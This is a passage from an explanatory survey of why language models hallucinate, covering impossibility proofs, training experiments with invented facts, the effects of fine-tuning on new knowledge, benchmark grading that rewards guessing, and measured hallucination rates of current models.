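Guo and Li give two reasons to expect this. First, methods that help a model generalise, such as weight decay and early stopping, also limit memorisation. Second, grammar and other regularities compete with arbitrary facts for the same capacity, and training tends to fit the regularities first because they reduce the loss more. Guo and Li cite as evidence an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters recalled only about 40% of the facts about people who appeared four times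 in training, and it produced grammatical but false profiles instead of giving no answer.

The LoRA runs also stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter, far less than the parameter count might suggest. But LoRA can make only restricted changes to a model, so this result does not show how much room ordinary pretraining leaves for facts. Nobody can yet use the theorem to calculate the hallucination rate of a commercial assistant, because its memory budget for a given type of fact is unknown.

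The limit comes from capacity, so it holds for every training method. Using an outside database avoids the limit, because the facts no longer have to fit in the model's weights. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the most important facts, which can lead it to use more of its memory for them.

### A correct answer chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base their argument on computability rather than statistics or memory limits. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any text and eventually returns an answer. The ground truth is a second function, f, which assigns exactly one correct answer to each question. They define a model as hallucinating with respect to f if it gets at least one question wrong no matter how many correct examples it has trained on.

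Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a program can list a collection of models, including every stage of each model's training. All current models belong to such a collection. Number the models and the questions, and choose the correct answer to each question so that it contradicts the model with the same number. With three models and yes-or-no questions, this might give:

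| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong at least once, and the same construction works for an infinite list of models. The ground truth is computable, because a program can find the correct answer to question 3 by running model 3 and changing its reply. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to question i can be chosen to differ from the replies of all the first i models, so each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

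The construction is like an exam in which someone writes the answer key after reading the candidates' answers. For any one computable key, some program gets every answer right. The proof therefore rules out a model that could learn every possible truth, but it does not identify a real-world question that a model must get wrong.

Xu and colleagues connect the theorem to practice by treating their formal world as part of the real one. They also list tasks that are too hard for particular models. A model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length cannot list every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet for all n, because there are 2ⁿ of them. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. These limits have little to do with birthdays or book titles, which take almost no computation to look up.

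Many readers draw a broader conclusion from the theorem. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers that developers should aim to manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them. That may be good advice, but a theorem about adversarial answer keys gives it little support.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. If a model answers any question outside its training data, they can construct a formal world in which that answer is wrong. This implies little about errors in the real world. For example, Kalai and colleagues describe a question-answering program with a database and a calculator. It correctly outputs 11 for 3 + 8, even though that answer is wrong in some formal world.

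Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem for individual models does not apply once a model has outside knowledge, since a database supplies information about the ground truth f beyond the training examples. But a finite database settles only the questions it covers. If the system answers all the others too, someone can still construct a ground truth that agrees with the database and contradicts the system elsewhere.

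### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never make a mistake. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets only the questions after the twentieth wrong will answer incorrectly with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one time in a million.

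In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this observation to reply to Xu and colleagues. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This ground truth must be uncomputable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never erred. They then prove that one training method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small for any ground truth, even an uncomputable one.

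The proof needs three conditions:

- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions users ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples.

To calculate in advance how many examples are enough, a developer also needs to know a limit on how common long questions are.

The training method is rote memorisation. The program stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to any other question. There are only finitely many short questions, and very long ones are rare enough to ignore, so a large enough training set will include nearly all the questions people are likely to ask.

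With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, more than 10³⁰ examples are required by Suzuki and colleagues' formula. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language or the world is structured. They do not suggest that anyone build such a program.

Their argument is a good reply to diagonalisation, because it shows that infinitely many errors can exist without users meeting them often. They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice must come from the data or the algorithm. This doesn't refute the other proofs, because the rote memoriser can have as much training data and memory as it needs, while Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns realistic amounts of training data and Guo and Li's concerns limited memory.

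### Covering a whole language without leaving it

A model that outputs only "I am a language model" never hallucinates. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses this example to show that validity alone is too weak a goal. A useful model also needs breadth, the ability to produce the full variety of valid text.

Their work builds on a game from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, and everything outside it is invalid. An adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, so that each string eventually appears. After every step, the learner must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner gets no feedback on whether its output was valid. It generates in the limit if,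 after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are new and valid, whether or not it can detect that point.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every list of candidate languages. This is surprising because learners usually cannot identify which language the adversary picked. Identifying the language is a harder task, and it also matters for training detectors.

Suppose integers stand in for strings, and the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set containing it and all larger integers. Once the adversary has shown 5, the learner can output 6, 7, 8 and so on, skipping any number already shown. Its output is always valid, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains all larger integers, but it never includes a number below 5.

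Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has a similar weakness. It keeps the candidates that fit every string shown so far and gives priority to those that lie inside earlier candidates on the list. At first it may choose too large a language and produce invalid strings. Later it produces only valid strings, but these may come from an ever thinner part of the language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this trade-off is unavoidable, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that it usually is. For example, suppose the adversary has shown every integer from −40 to 90. If the language starts at −40, then −41 is invalid, but if the language is all the integers, −41 is valid and a model that cannot produce it lacks breadth.

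Suppose a learner could always end up with exactly the right range of outputs. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's range is exactly the unseen numbers above 0. It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the range again excludes everything below the lowest number shown. Then it shows −2, and so on for ever. Every integer eventually appears, so the language is all the integers, but the learner has wrongly excluded valid numbers infinitely many times. If it had kept the lower numbers in its range, it would have failed on a language with a starting point.

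Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version for any list of candidates from which a learner cannot identify the language. A model with both validity and breadth would have a range that matched the language, so anyone who could check which strings lie in that range could identify the language. This check is possible for any model that writes one token at a time, including one that calls a code interpreter or another model. The result also holds when the training strings are random samples instead of an adversary's choice. It still holds if the model is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, provided its range eventually stops changing.

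The theorem does not establish how often invalid output occurs. A string belongs to the model's range if its probability is above zero, however small. Standard language models give every token some probability, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, they have full breadth and some risk of invalid output from the start. As with diagonalisation, errors that are proven possible may still be too rare to matter.

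The limit comes from training on valid examples alone, and it applies to any computable system that writes token by token. A model can avoid it by giving up breadth, for example by abstaining on doubtful topics. Adding an outside tool is not enough in itself. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also receives examples labelled as invalid can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list of candidates. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide this information. In the integer game, the learner could assume that every integer is valid until it saw one labelled invalid. If the language started at −40, seeing −41 labelled invalid would reveal exactly where it began.

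## Training experiments that track when false answers appear

The proofs set lower limits on a trained model's errors, but they don't show when those errors appear during training or whether real networks satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Researchers can study both questions by training small models on invented facts, because they then know exactly what the training data contains.

### Biographies of invented people

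Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer on biographies of 64,000 fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, degree subject, employer and current city. Each biography states these attributes in random order, one per sentence. The researchers wrote 25 sentence patterns for every attribute and kept five out of each person's training biographies. They tested the model on these five, so it could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

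The main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors. It was trained on about two million biographies, or roughly 32 per person.

Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's loss on the words that state an attribute. A model that knows nothing about individuals can do no better than match the overall frequency of each value, as with Lena's birth month. For 200 equally likely universities, this gives a loss of ln 200, or 5.3. The average of such values over the six attributes is the "no knowledge" baseline, and a lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people. Training went through three phases:

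- **General statistics.** The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take, and its loss fell to the baseline.
- **Plateau.** The loss stayed at the baseline for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
- **Knowledge of individuals.** The loss fell below the baseline as the model learned to connect names with attributes.

The same phases appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters.

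The model was still changing during the plateau. To recall a person's university, it first combines the parts of the name using attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier tokens while it processes a later one. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then look up what the model has stored about that name. Finally, attention carries the university to the point in the sentence where the model predicts it. Until this last connection forms, a wrong university is hard to trace back to the name during training, so the feed-forward layers learn slowly.

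To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved the model's attention patterns at several points in training. They then restarted training from the original weights and imposed the saved patterns. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the original plateau. Patterns from the first phase were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they put too much weight on words like "university" and too little on the name.

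The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. They define hallucination here as overconfidence about such people, which raises the loss above the baseline. Hallucination began shortly after the plateau, when the model was starting to learn about the people in its data and had begun to favour particular wrong answers for people it had not seen.

The model's answers would also have been false during the plateau, when it could only pick at random, as with Lena's birth month. It became confident in wrong answers as it acquired knowledge, plausibly because a lookup that returns a university for each familiar name also returns one for similar unfamiliar names.

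These errors arise because the test questions are about people outside the training distribution. Training never penalises the model for its answers about them, so nothing keeps its probabilities evenly spread. The singleton-rate theorem does not explain this result, because almost everyone in the training data appears many times and the singleton rate is therefore close to zero.

The model was still less confident about people who were not in its training data. On average, its top answer had a lower probability and its probabilities were more spread out. A detector could use this difference, but an average does not show how often the detector would misjudge individual answers. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the gap may shrink if a model of the same size has to store facts about more people, because its internal representations of their names would become harder to tell apart.

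### Testing the singleton prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested Kalai and Vempala's theorem by varying how often each fact appeared in training. They call the singleton rate the "monofact rate".

They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. The facts were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records, including repeats, and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

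The direction matches the theorem, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the simulations as confirming the theorem's prediction. The simulations are a weaker test of the theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate, which is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Under that bound, a hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is possible only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality. They tested only the general relationship because they found that the size of each effect varied considerably with the model and the data.

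Bigram models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with missing facts. They choose the year from the genre alone, so they can give one drama the year of another even after seeing both films many times. In a sample of fixed size, a higher singleton rate means more distinct films, so the model has more films to mix up. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the one in the theorem.

Transformers can use the whole record, so they are a better test. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations.

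Since miscalibration lowers the bound, Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination by repeating some of the training examples. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of T5-Small's training, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The effect depended on the type of model and the timing:

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
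|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | Fewer hallucinations (by 8–10%) | More hallucinations |

Repeating examples at both stages made little difference in any of the models. The theorem does not predict this pattern, and late repetition failed in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current assistants.

The 40% reduction may also be less useful than it sounds, because it applies to biographies the model writes without being asked about anyone in particular. A model can score better by reciting the repeated biographies more often, which does not help a user who asks about someone else. When the researchers asked T5-Small for specific facts, its error rate stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas ordinary training kept lowering it. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where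 they do not belong.

### Why fine-tuning on new facts causes errors

Instruction tuning can use example answers containing facts the model has never learned, and researchers had suspected that training on these answers teaches the model to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google.

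The researchers first tested which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 170 answers per question, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, it did worse on the test. A simple formula fitted the results well:

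test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned to answer, divided by the total number of training examples, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, but by less.

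Learning new facts also made the model less accurate on facts it had known well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of the model only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly. It got 95.6% right when they stopped training early, but 55.8% after it had learned all the new facts.

Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, and so does removing unknown facts from the data. A third option is to keep the questions but change their answers to "I don't know". With half of the examples unknown and early stopping, this had the following effect on the test:

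| Answers to unknown training questions | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers but also lost some correct ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on other known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained on known facts only, which shows that the unknown facts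 caused the decline.

Their proposed fix is self-distillation. The model first trains on the known questions for one pass, which teaches it the answer format. The researchers save a frozen copy, called the teacher, and continue training on known and unknown facts together. In simplified form, the new loss is

loss = next-token loss + KL(teacher ‖ model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the model's. It penalises the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, while the first term still trains it on the new answers.

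With this loss, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only some of the weights:

| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
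| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | About 91% |

Developers who want to teach a model a format but no new facts can update only the attention layers, and those who want to teach both can use self-distillation. Self-distillation also helped in a more realistic test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not reduce the quality of the model's responses.

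### Competing explanations for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it a general habit of answering without knowledge. Another possibility is that the model runs out of capacity and new facts displace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that facts about similar things interfere with each other.

To compare these explanations, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names and never by more than 4 with random codes.

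In their mathematical model of this effect, each place has a vector, k, that the network uses to look up its country. Learning a fact about a new place changes the scores of countries for an old place by an amount proportional to

k(new) · k(old)

This product is large when the network represents the two places similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, whereas learning about a random code has little effect on it. In another test with 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. The model forgot less as the names' representations became less like those of real cities, with losses falling from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1.

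This is good evidence against a shortage of room, because the model stored a million coded places with little damage. It also counts against a habit of guessing on every question, but a model could still learn to guess only when a question contains something that looks like a name.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that similarity matters, in this case between the wordings of questions. They taught a model about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on reasoning tasks about others who weren't in its earlier training. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

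Even a small number of fine-tuning examples about people's degree subjects did serious harm when all of them were new to the model, but the same number did much less harm when mixed with examples on that topic that the model already knew. A developer who checks only the overall share of new facts could miss this problem.

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors partly to attention. After training on new facts, the model's attention to the person's name in a question fell, and its attention to the surrounding words rose. Limiting changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the errors. But on real-world questions, accuracy improved under this limit even though attention to names fell further, so lost attention to names cannot be the whole cause.

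Other experiments suggest that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography model on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns barely changed. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention. Kaplan and colleagues produced nearly the full loss of knowledge by updating only the feed-forward layers. Changes to stored associations are therefore enough to cause the damage, although shifts in attention may add to it.

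Including known facts in the fine-tuning data can also limit the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that mixing in biographies of the original people partly restored the lost knowledge. Dang and colleagues saved known examples for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than when they shuffled the same examples in with the rest.

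### From small models to large ones

Experiments with invented facts are good at establishing causes because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed, but they cannot show how often a commercial assistant hallucinates. In the main biography experiment, the invented people are all equally obscure, whereas real people range from Einstein to Lena. A large model therefore probably has no single plateau, and may have learned a great deal about famous people while having only general statistics for everyone else. The experiments also don't include reinforcement learning.

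Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used more realistic training conditions. They continued the normal pretraining of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, and added a few made-up passages, such as one about a government of Mars. The probability of the correct words jumped after the model trained on a passage, then declined as it trained on other text. If too much time passes before a fact appears again, the gain disappears, and the model may never learn the fact however long training lasts.

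Kalai and Vempala's memorising algorithm keeps every fact after one reading, but OLMo does not. This matters for the singleton-rate theorem because a real model may make errors about facts it has seen once as well as those it has never seen. Chang and colleagues also found that OLMo forgot exact copies of a passage faster than paraphrases, which is a reason for caution about using Miao and Kearns's repetition method in pretraining.

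Dang and colleagues confirmed their main fine-tuning findings in a larger model, with 32 billion parameters. Developers can use this evidence when choosing fine-tuning examples. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the makers of Llama 3 chose examples that matched what the model had already learned.

### Wrong answers about known facts

Outside researchers cannot retrain commercial models with different facts, but they can check whether a model that gives a wrong answer knows the facts it needed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The model has to choose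 between the two names without searching the web. The researchers separately asked it about the deciding fact for each scientist.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when the model knew both facts | Share of all errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
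| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Missing knowledge made errors more likely, but 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst made 3.4%. The models could compare the candidates well when given the facts, but had trouble recalling the right fact and applying it while answering a different question. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because the researchers used Gemini to help write the questions.

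Hu and colleagues propose that common associations from pretraining override the detail that decides the correct answer. Their theorem shows that the more frequent association wins, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative likelihood of the two candidates. This amounts to assuming that the model ignores the detail, which is the behaviour that needs explaining.

All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which does not fit a simple preference for famous names. The researchers suggest that narrower associations cause the errors, such as a link between a person and an award. They could not see the training data, so they could not measure how common these associations were, and they do not claim that frequency is the only cause.

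They also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious cue points to the wrong action. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the 500 questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. Each prompt contains the detail needed to choose correctly, so a missing fact about a rare person or event cannot explain these errors. Whether they count as hallucinations depends on the definition.

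Hu and colleagues chose questions that were likely to mislead a model and gave it only two answers to choose from. Their results show that a model can get facts wrong even when it knows them, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where a model can also invent an answer or abstain.

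## Grading incentives and the rates measured in current models

Hu and colleagues gave each model two names to choose from, but in ordinary use a model that doesn't know the answer can say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because most tests count "I don't know" as a failure and developers tune models to do well on tests.

Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

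Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. One abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on every test graded this way. Web search does not change the incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful.

### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine, including the science exam GPQA, the software-repair test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the rubric suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, and it may occasionally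 accept a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not remove the incentive to guess. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test can remove that habit, because dropping the word barely affects a model's other scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that gives no credit for it.

The review shows that the incentive exists, but it does not measure how strongly developers respond to it. Benchmark grading can shape a model if its developer uses benchmark scores to compare training methods, or uses the same right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both are plausible, but a developer could also reward something else.

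### Stating a confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model, in the instructions for each question, how confident it should be before it answers. With a target of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that is 60% sure of its answer faces these choices:

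| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile for any model whose confidence is above 67%.

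India's JEE engineering entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and many hallucination tests have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties too, and to state the confidence target in the instructions. If the penalty is not disclosed, the choice of penalty decides the ranking, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. If the target is stated, one model can adjust its behaviour to it and do best at every setting.

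### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

To follow such instructions, a model must be able to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. One source of that estimate is the probability it gives to each possible answer, and OpenAI's multiple-choice plots for GPT-4 suggest that reinforcement learning can make those probabilities less reliable.

Right-or-wrong rewards could produce this result. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, and these are the true chances. It is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it draws its answer at random from those probabilities, and 60% of the time if it always picks A. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A still has a 60% chance of being correct. The plots compare GPT-4 only before and after the whole process, so they do not show that these rewards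 caused the result.

A model with distorted answer probabilities might still abstain at the right times if it can estimate its chance of being right in some other way. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when that chance is above the stated confidence target and otherwise says "I don't know". An auditor can check for this by asking the same questions under several targets and comparing the accuracy and error rates. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which would sound odd in most conversations.

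### The price of abstaining

Developers can also use the confidence-target score as a reward in training. The cost is that a model trained to abstain on doubtful questions will decline some that it would have answered correctly. Take a model that faces 100 questions and judges its chances accurately. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30, and 10% on the last 30. Its expected results are:

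| Target t | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 36 | 4 | 60 |

Moving from 0 to 0.5 removes 27 errors and loses three right answers. Going on to 0.75 removes 12 more errors but loses 18 right answers. The first step towards caution loses fewer right answers than later steps because it removes the wildest guesses.

When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions, it avoided five wrong answers for every right one it lost.

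OpenAI's models provide an early illustration from commercial products. In the company's plain-language account of the research, Kalai and colleagues compare two of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4, both below the 0 that a program would score by always abstaining. The newer model abstained more often with little loss of accuracy, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

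### Reading a hallucination rate

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of factual recall, which originally had 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. The company now uses a version with 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools, and a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

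The benchmark's hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it is much higher than the share of all its answers that are false. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly at its highest effort setting and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. So about 12% of its replies are wrong and 9% are partial answers or abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

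This measure can also rise when a model improves, so it is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Fable 5.2 now leaves nine of every hundred questions unanswered or half answered. If it learned the answers to five of those nine, it would make no new errors, but its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%).

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The following month, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

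The leaderboard gives upper bounds on these models' accuracy. Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its accuracy is below 79%. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest is 64, so no other model scores above 64. Carbon's net score is a − 0.11 × (1 − a), where a is its accuracy, so a is at most 68%. The same calculation gives upper bounds for Opus 5.5 and Argon.

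| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | Below 79% | At least 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 57% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | At most 76% | At least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | At most 68% | 4–11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | At most 65% | 1–4% |

The gap between the Gemini models and the others is therefore real, whatever their exact accuracy. Even if Carbon had answered nothing correctly, only 11% of its replies would have been wrong, which is less than the minimum for Astra. But the Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, by at least 11 percentage points for Carbon and 14 for Argon. A user might prefer Fable 5.2 if they can easily check its answers, and Argon otherwise.

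### What the spread shows about inevitability

A low rate alone proves little, because a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Kalai and colleagues point out that small models can sometimes identify their limits more easily. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but if it has learned a little, it has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

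Carbon is better evidence because it had the best AA-Omniscience result of any model when it came out. A finished model can evidently answer many hard questions and still decline most of those it would get wrong. This counts against the claim that base models' guessing must persist through post-training. It does not show that anyone can eliminate hallucination, since even Argon gives some wrong answers and the benchmark covers only short factual questions.

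Comparing two successive Google models gives a rough sense of how much accuracy is lost when a model abstains more often. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis measured their accuracies at 56% and 55%, respectively. Combined with Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score of 33, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 38% of all replies to 22%, while accuracy fell by one point. Google may also have improved the model's knowledge, offsetting some of the accuracy lost to abstaining, so the true loss could be larger.

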